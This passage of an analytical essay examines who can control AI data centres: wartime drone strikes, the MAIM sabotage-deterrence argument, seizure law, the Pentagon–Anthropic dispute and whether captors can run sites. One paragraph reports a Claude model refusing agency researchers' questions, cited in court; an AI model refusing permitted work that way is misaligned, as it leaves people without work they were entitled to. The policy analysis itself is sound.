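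In September, Tom's Hardware reported the Wall Street Journal's finding that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the fifth of the campus it was expected to take. The war can explain only part of this, since the plan was already ten months old when the first drone hit an AWS site. OpenAI was also still pursuing business in the country, and signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

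Work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf generally continued, according to EnterpriseAM. Microsoft announced over $10 billion of investment in the region by 2030, although only $2 billion of it was new. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), an Oracle executive said the company was opening more sites because demand was "huge", but he was reluctant to say where they all were. He also said customers were postponing routine purchases.

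However, announcements are a poor measure of deterred investment, because companies seldom announce the projects they decide against. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the Middle East, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about committing new money there. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote *The Compute Coalition*, thought that many companies were waiting to see what happened. Before the war, he had opposed building American AI data centres in the region, so he may be more inclined than most to see hesitation.

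A rough calculation suggests why building continued. Suppose a 1-gigawatt site costs $30 billion and earns $24 billion a year, close to the American estimate of nearly $200 million a month for each 100 MW. Suppose also that it has a 5 per cent chance each year of being destroyed, and that replacing it takes two years.

- The expected loss of the site itself is 5 per cent of $30 billion, or $1.5 billion a year.
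- The expected loss of income is 5 per cent of $48 billion, or $2.4 billion a year.

Together they come to $3.9 billion, or about 16 per cent of a year's revenue. An investor might accept that in exchange for cheap energy and quick permits. If the annual risk were 20 per cent, the expected loss would be $15.6 billion, or 65 per cent of revenue, and hardly anyone would build. The strikes so far may therefore have deterred little investment, but a few more could deter a great deal.

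### Which losses amount to control

A strike that interrupts a service denies its use, but usually only until the operator finds other machines. Yandex took a few weeks to do this. A large AI cluster could be harder to replace, because someone else would need to have thousands of accelerators free.

Destroying data mostly harms its owners and gives the attacker no control over what anyone computes. Model weights are also data, so a developer would lose a model if the only copy was in the destroyed building. Keeping only one copy would be very careless, because weights are easy to copy.

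Destroying hardware comes closest to controlling AI, but only if the owner can't replace it. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set Russian AI back because Russia cannot easily replace its A100s, which are an American design. Ukraine could destroy chips, but the loss was hard to repair largely because of American export controls. Those controls would currently make such a loss easier to repair in the UAE. A rule from July lets G42 and its cloud company buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), and several American companies have similar access for their own projects there. The same bombs would therefore deprive Russia of computing power for much longer than they would the UAE.

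It is less clear how much AI capability Russia had to lose. Mikhail Klimarev, an internet-freedom activist, told Hürriyet Daily News that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects minimal effects on the global race because Russia was already far behind. He cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that it lags by as much as three to five years. Sberbank has put the gap at six to nine months, but it develops AI itself and has reason to make the gap look small.

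Destruction is also a poor way to bargain, because a state that has destroyed a data centre can only promise to leave others alone. By contrast, the US government could offer to let Anthropic's models return in June, and the Rapid Support Forces could offer to restart Sudan's networks.

Iran tried to use this kind of leverage in October. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of its parliament, warned governments and firms in the region not to provide "finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies. If they had obeyed, Iran would have influenced where companies build AI data centres without holding any of them. At least some firms did not obey, since OpenAI made agreements in Abu Dhabi within weeks. Even if the threat had worked, it might only have moved the investment to another country.

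### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that threats of sabotage can restrain the most powerful states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

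*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states have a strong reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence first. A state that built it and kept control of it might be able to dominate every other state, and if that state lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres, although the paper says bombing would probably be unnecessary. If every state expects its rivals to do this, none should expect to gain from racing. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

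Such a threat deters only if rivals can see the project, can set it back through sabotage, and believe they can attack without starting a much larger war. Suppose racing costs a state 40 units and winning is worth *V*. If rivals have a probability *P* of stopping the project, racing is worth *V*(1 − *P*) − 40 on average. The state therefore loses on average only if *P* is above 1 − 40/*V*. *P* is the product of the chances that rivals notice in time, dare to attack, and succeed.

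| Value of winning | *P* must be above | If the three chances are equal, each must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 58% |
| 100 | 60% | 84% |
| 400 | 90% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 99% |

The threat is therefore least convincing when the prize is largest, which is a problem for MAIM as a theory about superintelligence. The calculation somewhat understates the threat, because rivals can attack more than once, as Iran did in Bahrain, and can also punish a state that races. But nuclear deterrence depends on fewer conditions. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also doubted the nuclear comparison in a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear deterrent threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first at something its rival is building.

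Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that rivals might miss a breakthrough that comes from better methods rather than more chips, or attack because of a false alarm. The 2026 strikes showed only that states can find large buildings. A satellite can also show roughly how much power a site uses, but not what its chips are doing. Colossus 1 probably looked much the same from above after it switched from training xAI's model to running Anthropic's. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend more transparency and inspections, which could help, but states would have to agree to them while threatening to sabotage each other.

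The 2026 record gives some support to the claim that strikes set AI projects back, but mainly for weak projects. Russia had few advanced chips and no easy way to buy more. A leading American or Chinese developer could move training to machines that were serving customers, if it had saved the unfinished model's weights elsewhere. Colossus 2, the largest known AI site, has about 8 per cent of the power capacity of the sites that Epoch AI tracks, and those sites hold an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute. If compute is proportional to power, destroying Colossus 2 would remove about 4 per cent of the world's AI compute. The loss might still delay a model by months if that model needed one enormous cluster and the developer had no other.

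The evidence on escalation is even harder to apply. Russia did not use its nuclear weapons in response to the loss of Yandex's data centres, which suggests that such strikes can stay limited. But Russia and Ukraine had been at war for more than four years and were already bombing each other's energy supplies, so attacking data centres added little. A peacetime strike by the United States or China on the other's data centres would be a very large escalation. OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects attacks on data centres even in conflicts short of war. The 2026 strikes don't test this prediction, because they all took place during wars.

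The prospect of retaliation also did not prevent Russia and Ukraine from exchanging strikes on data centres. Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres even though Ukrainian drones could reach its own. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky did not explicitly claim the first Yandex strike, but said that his country always responds "in mirror-like fashion". These strikes are only weak evidence against MAIM, which concerns much higher stakes. Russia may also have thought that it had less to lose, or that its air defences would work.

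### Backups, dispersal and hardening

Backups abroad were the most successful defence in 2026, as MiroHost showed. Ukraine stores critical government data on servers in allied European countries, while Russia requires companies to keep data at home, according to Hürriyet Daily News. After the strikes, some Russian businesses looked into hosting in Kazakhstan, and Yandex began turning on backups by default for new virtual machines. Gulf customers are discussing "digital embassies" with Oracle, under which a country's cloud could move abroad and remain under that country's law. A backup abroad depends on the host state honouring the arrangement, so the owner reduces the risk of bombing but takes on a risk of political interference.

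Backup data centres in the same country protect against accidents much better than against enemy attacks. If a company has six data centres, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a disabling accident in any year, three or more would fail in the same year about once in 50,000 years. Yandex lost three data centres in four days because Ukraine chose to attack them together.

Dispersing data centres makes a campaign of strikes harder. If an attacker can destroy three sites before defences improve, a 5-gigawatt project loses everything if it is on one campus, but only 30 per cent if it is split equally across ten sites. But ten sites need ten sets of guards, engineers and air defences, so more people's obedience matters. They also need a power supply spread around the country. At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's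 AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

Splitting up a cluster also slows training. Thousands of accelerators must constantly exchange results, and longer links make them wait longer, so the same budget often buys less useful computing, as Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains. Dispersing data centres affects inference much less, so it may protect a country's ability to run AI models better than its ability to train them.

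Ordinary data-centre security is meant to keep out intruders on the ground. Operators can add nets, screens and jammers to protect against drones, and governments can provide interceptors. The law usually forbids companies from jamming or shooting down drones without official permission, and some newer drones send no radio signals, according to Stokel-Walker. Air defence is also scarce. An analyst at the Eurasia Group told Hürriyet Daily News that Russia does not have enough to cover such a large country.

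The UAE is considering building some data centres underground and putting those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought that burying data centres would add years to construction and cost far more. If a great power did so anyway, it would weaken the deterrence they describe, which depends on every state's projects remaining vulnerable. Rivals might reasonably see the digging as preparation for a race and have a reason to attack before it was finished. The UAE's plan is easier to see as defensive, because Iran has already threatened its data centres.

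Governments may also take over sites if they think the owners have failed to protect them. In August, two months before the Yandex strikes, President Vladimir Putin gave the Russian state the power to take control of critical infrastructure that it judges poorly protected against drones.

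## Can a captured data centre be made to work for its captor?

Whoever takes over a poorly protected data centre still has to run it. At the imagined 300 MW site, that would require people in seven roles to cooperate every day, and several of them may work for companies in another city or country. A government that takes over a domestic company's site can give lawful orders to nearly all of them. A government that hosts a foreign company's site can give orders to the people in the building, but often not to the administrators abroad. An armed faction can only threaten the people it can reach.

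The table assumes that each of these captors already holds the building, and that the owner does not want to help.

| What the site needs | Home government | Host government of a foreign company's site | Armed faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator credentials | Can order the operator to use them as told | Can order local staff, but headquarters may cancel their access | Only those of people on the site, until someone cancels them |
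| Model weights | Can demand a copy, if the law allows it | Perhaps stored on the site, with the keys abroad | The same, with no legal way to demand the keys |
| Software updates | Continue while suppliers obey | Stop if the supplier or its home state says so | None |
| Spare parts | Can have priority over other buyers | May need a foreign export licence | Whatever is in the storeroom |
| Engineers | Can hire them, but can't make them stay | Local technicians, fewer senior engineers | Whoever has not left |

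All three could run a different model, because developers have published the weights of many capable ones. A captor who can make the machines accept instructions may therefore not need the weights of the company it has displaced.

### What the law lets Washington order

The Defense Production Act dates from September 1950, early in the Korean War. Title I lets the US president require a company to accept a contract that national defence needs and to perform it ahead of other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the government pay for new capacity through loans and promises to buy. Presidents have used the Act to build up aluminium and titanium production and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, as jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, recounts. In 2023 President Biden used it to make AI developers report safety-test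 results and large compute clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

Title I suits orders for compute fairly well. A cloud operator sells time on standard machines, so an official could order it to run the army's jobs first, and the operator would know how to comply. Title I is harder to apply to a demand for a model that behaves differently from the one on sale. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and a developer could try both arguments. The maximum fine for disobeying is $10,000, which the imagined site earns in less than a minute, but the Act also allows up to a year in prison.

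Title I also excludes contracts of employment, so the president can use the Act to order a company to do a job but not to order an engineer to stay at the company and do it.

### Seized factories and the steel case

The Act originally also let the government requisition property, under Title II, but Congress allowed that title to lapse in 1953. Before then, American presidents had taken over private plants dozens of times, mostly during the Second World War and usually because of a labour dispute. Officials tended to leave the existing managers in charge.

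Government seizure restarted work at some sites but not others. In June 1941, about 2,500 soldiers took over a North American Aviation factory in California during a strike, and aircraft production resumed within days. In May 1943, President Roosevelt seized the coal mines and put his interior secretary, Harold Ickes, in charge. The miners walked out again in June and in the autumn, and the dispute ended only when Ickes agreed a wage deal with their union in November. Soldiers could not have built the aircraft or dug the coal themselves, and holding the mines did not ensure that the miners would work.

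In April 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to run the mills for the United States, and the companies sued. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no power to seize the mills, because no statute gave it to him. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, did allow some seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. It had called the Act's procedure too cumbersome and time-consuming for the crisis. The mills went back to their owners, and the steelworkers struck for 53 days.

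Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, weakest when Congress has ruled it out, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. A president who seized an AI data centre without a new statute would have uncertain authority at best, and a judge might well count the lapse of Title II against him.

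This legal protection may be weaker than it sounds. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days before he lost in court, and the companies' presidents obeyed him in the meantime. A US president who needed a data centre for only a few weeks could lose the case and still get what he wanted. Congress can also change the law. jhallard assumes that a government will find a legal way to take a data centre if the stakes are high enough, and asks what the government would have once it did.

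### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon came close to testing this, over a model it was already running. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it did not think Claude was safe or reliable enough for those uses.

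On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is too dangerous to buy from and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

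Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose to exclude the company. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March the Pentagon issued formal designations under two statutes.

In the court case, Anthropic gave evidence that after it supplies a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what the Pentagon asks it. The government did not rebut this. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon was therefore in nearly the position a captor would want. It had a working copy that the developer could not switch off, although it could not make the next version.

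But it had not chosen how the model was trained. A deployed Claude model stays the same until someone replaces it, and Anthropic trains the replacement. If training has made the model refuse a task, the holder can argue with it, use a different model or retrain it. This worried two of the three appeal judges at a hearing in May. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," said Judge Gregory Katsas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the model a black box. That describes every current AI model, as the government conceded in California, so it is a weak reason to exclude one company.

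The courts have disagreed, partly because they were applying different statutes. On 27 August the California court struck down one designation, made under a statute that covers sabotage by an "adversary". The court found that the government's real aim was to punish Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), which it had declined to suspend in April (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). That designation was made under a statute that covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the person need not intend harm (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

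By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. This seems to be a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If so, it is poor evidence about military use, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic later fixed the problem.

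The Pentagon's worry is still reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces real uncertainty if a supplier keeps a say over lawful uses of something a mission depends on. But OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Either the Pentagon can accept such limits, or it expects OpenAI to interpret them more permissively.

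Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

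The ban was never complete. At the start of December, Anthropic made its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 available on Amazon's government cloud to vetted public-sector security teams, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

In March, Hegseth denied Anthropic its customers with a few letters and announcements. To force Anthropic to build a new model, he would have needed its researchers to spend weeks or months training it, and to do it well. The Commerce Department's order in June was also an act of denial. The US government has not yet tried to force a leading developer to build something.

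### Does the value leave with the researchers?

jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI lab, thinks that force would destroy much of what the government wanted. A steel mill has a recipe. An AI lab's best results depend on judgments that nobody has written down, and a handful of researchers in each speciality can make the difference between leading and being average. They can leave at will, California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and many are already rich.

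In the essay's scenario, the government compels a lab to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain requests. The lab complies, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers resign within a month, and reorganising their teams slows everyone else. Investors worry about political interference, which makes it harder for the lab to pay for compute. The government rescues the company in return for board seats, and ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

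The scenario is invented, and each step depends on the one before. As real evidence, jhallard cites Meta, which had hired star researchers for tens of millions of dollars each but had not caught up with the leading labs at the time of writing. This shows that money does not buy a good team quickly, but it is less clear that coercion breaks up an existing one. Some researchers might stay because they supported the government, or because the rival labs had received the same order.

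The argument is also about making the next model, but a captor may be content with the present one. Finished weights and working hardware are enough for inference, and the weights do not get worse when the researchers leave. jhallard calls a seized model "a depreciating asset" because competitors would overtake it within months, but this matters less if the captor needs the model only briefly. If a model's advantage over its rivals halved every six months, for example, a captor who needed it for six months would still have half the advantage at the end.

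| How long the captor uses the model | Average advantage, compared with the first day |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% |
| 6 months | 72% |
| 2 years | 34% |

In an emergency that lasts a month, the captor loses almost nothing by losing the researchers. Some uses, such as reading citizens' messages, involve no rival. A government would probably find a model nearly as useful for this after two years, because ordinary people's messages do not become harder to read when other companies release better models. So the tacit-knowledge argument is stronger against a government that wants to lead the world in AI than against one that wants to monitor its critics.

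Even retraining needs fewer people than inventing the next model. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example retrained licensed weights for its own purposes. A home government could also give the data centre to a more willing developer. jhallard estimates that repurposing existing capacity could take weeks, if the other lab can get it working. Colossus 1 has already switched from training one company's model to running another's, although its owner was willing. A country with several leading labs is therefore a much better place to seize a data centre than a country with one. Some researchers who resign from the lab that lost the data centre may join the lab that received it.

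The Cairo Review expects Washington to avoid seizing AI labs for as long as it can, because a takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability and intellectual property that would take a long time to settle. It expects the government to first demand information about new models, then attach conditions to their release, then draw the labs into classified work with priority access to chips and power. China's government has far more power over its companies, so it has less need to seize them, and seizing them would also risk driving away the engineers it depends on. On this view, a state that wants AI labs to work for it gets more from making them dependent on it than from seizing them by force.

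That could change if AI took over more of the engineers' work, in which case waiting might be the government's best option.

### Sites that foreign companies run

Many governments want data centres on their own soil because they think location gives them control. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* by finding out who operates such sites. They searched for projects in 193 countries outside the United States, using an AI search tool, web searches and industry databases, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in all. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there.

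| Operator | All projects | Share of value | AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including sites in China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but these are the expensive ones and make up about half of the total value. Where the operator is known, their share of the value is about 75 per cent. Domestic companies outside China have only 11 per cent. Sites that governments paid for at home may also be subject to another country's law.

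As with the American-run server in Germany, the operator's home state has a claim as well as the host state. Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If 48 per cent of the remainder is added, Washington might have a legal claim to about 76 per cent of world capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The figure for AI could be higher. The same calculation gives about 88 per cent when it uses Epoch AI's estimate that 72 per cent of recent AI compute is American and the 56 per cent share for AI projects.

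These numbers are rough because investment is an imperfect proxy for computing power, more than a third of the value has no known operator, and China publishes little about its sites. The data also predate most of the largest AI projects, including Stargate UAE. More important for a dispute, Richardson and colleagues stress that a claim to jurisdiction is not control, which also depends on enforcement, agreements between states and the company's cooperation.

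A company that does cooperate can disable a customer's services remotely, without anyone entering the data centre. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, many of them in the Netherlands. Microsoft, which had faced months of protest from some of its employees, opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the reviewers had looked at Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's data, so an operator apparently doesn't need to see what a customer is doing to stop it.

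The unit probably kept its archive despite Microsoft's decision. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. A link of 100 gigabits per second could carry that much in about seven and a half days, and Microsoft cut off the services seven weeks after the article. An operator has more reason to act at once against a host government that seizes a site than Microsoft had against this unit, which was a customer.

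Suppose a host government puts police at the gates of a site whose administrators work in Seattle. The police can stop the machines by cutting the power, and the administrators can stop them by withdrawing access, but neither can make them do useful work without the other. The site will therefore run only for purposes that both accept, unless the host can find engineers to install its own control plane or persuade local staff to ignore headquarters. In 2025, for example, the Chinese subsidiary of the chipmaker Nexperia broke with its Dutch head office. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose chips they could identify, so a dispute with the US government could also end the site's supply of replacements.

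Poland has tried to settle the matter in advance. On 27 November 2026 it signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for Maven Smart System, battlefield-analysis software made by the American company Palantir. Poland's defence minister said that its military would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that nobody has independently checked this claim. It is also unclear who would update the software and what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in the third year. Holding the keys would probably protect Poland from being locked out overnight, but it would not keep the software up to date in a long war.

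The United States could also lose this kind of power by using it. Each time an American company cuts off service to a foreign customer, other governments have more reason to choose a different supplier, and The Cairo Review predicts that some of them will turn to openly published Chinese models.

### Armed captors and the Zaporizhzhia plant

An armed faction has no legal claim on anybody. When it takes the building, it gets the backup fuel, a storeroom, the 35 or so people on duty, and machines that may still be running their last instructions. From outside, the owner can cancel the staff's credentials, and the utility and network carriers can cut their services unless the faction controls those companies too.

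The faction might get the model's weights. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* cites a Financial Times report that security reviews put both companies at or below the third of five levels in a framework for protecting weights, which covers theft by physical access as well as hacking. But the reviews concern highly skilled government hackers, and a militia may have nobody as skilled. Even with the weights, it would need administrators to run the model.

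A shortage of spare parts would limit training much sooner than inference. Suppose that 5 per cent of the imagined site's 150,000 accelerators fail each year, or about one every 70 minutes. If the whole site is training one model, each failure may interrupt the job until technicians find the fault and restart it. If the site is answering separate requests, each failure only reduces capacity slightly, and after a year without repairs 95 per cent of the accelerators would still work. Pumps, switches and cooling units would probably cause problems earlier.

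A captor who wanted only inference could also run a small part of the site. One per cent of it is 21 racks with about 1,500 accelerators, which a much smaller crew could look after. But servers and networking on that scale cost only about $78 million. A faction that can capture and hold a large data centre could probably find that much money and run its own machines somewhere less conspicuous. Capturing a giant site therefore makes sense mainly for someone who needs all of it, and such a captor would depend on the most people.

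The longest recent test of whether a captor can run complicated machinery with the other side's staff is the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in south-eastern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Russian troops captured it on 4 March 2022. The Ukrainian operators kept working under armed guard, and specialists from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, joined them. For the next six months, the plant kept supplying electricity to the Ukrainian grid while Russia held it.

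In October 2022, a few days after Russian forces had briefly detained the plant's Ukrainian director, President Putin decreed that a new Russian company would operate the plant. The company's managers pressed the staff to sign contracts, and in February 2024 they stopped admitting anyone who had not signed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has had inspectors there since September 2022, reported that about 4,500 people then worked for the Russian company, compared with about 11,500 at the plant before the war.

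The captors therefore got enough obedience to keep the reactors safe, but they did not get electricity. The last reactor stopped generating in September 2022, and all six were still shut down more than three years later. The loss of staff can explain only part of this. Fighting repeatedly cut the plant's power lines, and the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 drained the reservoir that had supplied its cooling water.

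In some ways an AI data centre would be harder to run under occupation than a nuclear plant. A cloud operator may be able to lock everyone out within minutes from another city, while a nuclear plant's owner can't switch it off remotely. Rosatom also had thousands of people who already knew that type of Soviet-designed reactor. A faction that captured a data centre would need a friendly state or AI company to send it engineers, as Russia's telecom companies did for the occupiers of Kherson.

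The nuclear workers also had a reason to stay that data-centre staff would not have. Reactor fuel needs cooling long after a shutdown, and many of the workers lived with their families in the town beside the plant. Walking out could have caused an accident that harmed their neighbours more than it harmed the Russian army. If their captors let them go home, data-centre engineers could stay away without endangering anyone nearby, although people elsewhere may lose a service they depend on.

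On the other hand, the captor of a data centre needs far fewer people. Zaporizhzhia lost about 7,000 workers and still had enough to look after its reactors. The imagined site has only 150 workers, so its captor might be able to pay each of them very generously or watch each of them closely. But the captor would be in serious trouble if the dozen who understood the cooling system had already left.

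## When do staff, guards and soldiers refuse?

A cooling engineer has power over whoever has seized the facility only if she is prepared to refuse orders. Most people obey most orders, because those who refuse may be punished and somebody else may do the work anyway. An employee may lose her job, and a soldier may go to prison.

In a dispute over an American site, five groups would have to decide whose orders to follow.

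| Group | Answers to | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians on the site | The operator, a contractor or a customer | Repairs stop, and the machines run until something important fails |
| Remote administrators | The operator's head office | The machines get no new instructions |
| Private guards | A security firm working for the operator or landlord | Somebody else has to hold the gates |
| Local police | An elected sheriff, or a chief who works for the city | Nobody removes the people whom an owner wants out |
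| Soldiers | The president, or the state's governor in the case of the National Guard | The government can't hold the site against resistance |

The civilians in the first three rows can resign at any time, and the technicians would probably find other work quickly. Hourly maintenance and installation jobs at data centres pay roughly 42 per cent more than similar jobs elsewhere, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Guards are easier to replace than technicians. They have little reason to fight for a client's building, so they would presumably call the police if armed strangers arrived.

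*Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion piece in Police1 by a writer with decades in policing, warns that officers may not learn how important a data centre is until they reach the gate. It argues that companies and police should agree in advance on who can authorise emergency access. If two managers at the site each claim to be in charge, an officer will probably tell them to take the dispute to a judge, which favours whoever is already inside.

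Federal courts rely on the US Marshals, who belong to the Justice Department, to enforce their rulings. The marshals should be dependable in a dispute between two companies, but perhaps less so if the president's administration loses the case.

The National Guard is hard to classify because command of it can pass overnight from a governor to the president. In June 2025 President Trump took command of 4,000 California Guard soldiers and sent them to Los Angeles against the governor's wishes. A district judge blocked the deployment, but three appeals judges let it go ahead. In December the Supreme Court refused to let Trump send the Guard into Illinois for the time being, because the government had not identified any authority for soldiers to enforce the law there, according to WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025). That same month, the federalised troops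 in Los Angeles received orders to leave. On 23 October 2026 the three appeals judges ruled two to one that the Los Angeles order had exceeded the president's authority, as Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reports. The president could still try to use the Insurrection Act, which gives him much stronger powers.

### Sites on Army bases

Some of these groups would matter much less if the data centre were on a military base. In March 2026 the Army conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle to develop about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre company CyrusOne to develop about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army expects initial operations at Fort Bliss by fiscal 2027 and at Dugway by 2029, according to CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*. On 19 November it invited proposals for nine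 other bases, where developers would build power plants and could add data centres, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026). Proposals are due in January.

The technicians at Fort Bliss and Dugway would still work for private companies, which would build, operate and manage the data centres, according to Nieberg's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (2026). But the Army would be the landlord and control entry to the sites. Under the U.S. Code, it can revoke such a lease at any time, unless its secretary decides that omitting this power from the lease would promote national defence or the public interest. The nine new leases would initially run for 25 years. Companies can't negotiate the main terms, and the Army will generally reject any financing that restricts its right to terminate, according to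 Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026). An Army secretary who wanted to remove a tenant might therefore be able to close the gates first and leave the tenant to sue.

State and local officials would have less say than usual because some of the nine bases are under exclusive federal jurisdiction, which may limit what states and counties can regulate there. The local utility would probably also have less control over the site, because each developer must be able to start supplying the base with electricity within an hour of a grid failure and continue for at least 14 days.

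All this mainly helps the Army deny use of the machines, since it would still need the tenant's staff to run them. The balance of power between the Army and the staff might be different at the kind of data centre the Army most wants, a hardened and isolated one for Top Secret work. Staff there would presumably need security clearances, which the government could threaten to withdraw. That threat would give it more influence over each technician, but the clearance requirement would also leave it with far fewer possible replacements.

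### Why soldiers seldom refuse

American soldiers must obey lawful orders, but they can't excuse an obvious crime by saying they were ordered to commit it. The best-known case is the massacre at My Lai in 1968, when American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. Lieutenant William Calley said he had been following orders, but the court answered that even the most ignorant person in the Army would have known such an order was "palpably illegal", according to War on the Rocks.

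An order to take over a data centre would rarely be that clear. A soldier would probably hear it as an order to guard a building, check passes and keep certain people out, which is ordinary work for soldiers. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial (2019), a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier disobeys it "at the peril of the subordinate". A military judge decides later whether the order was lawful. Conscience is no excuse for disobeying, and the maximum penalty in wartime is death.

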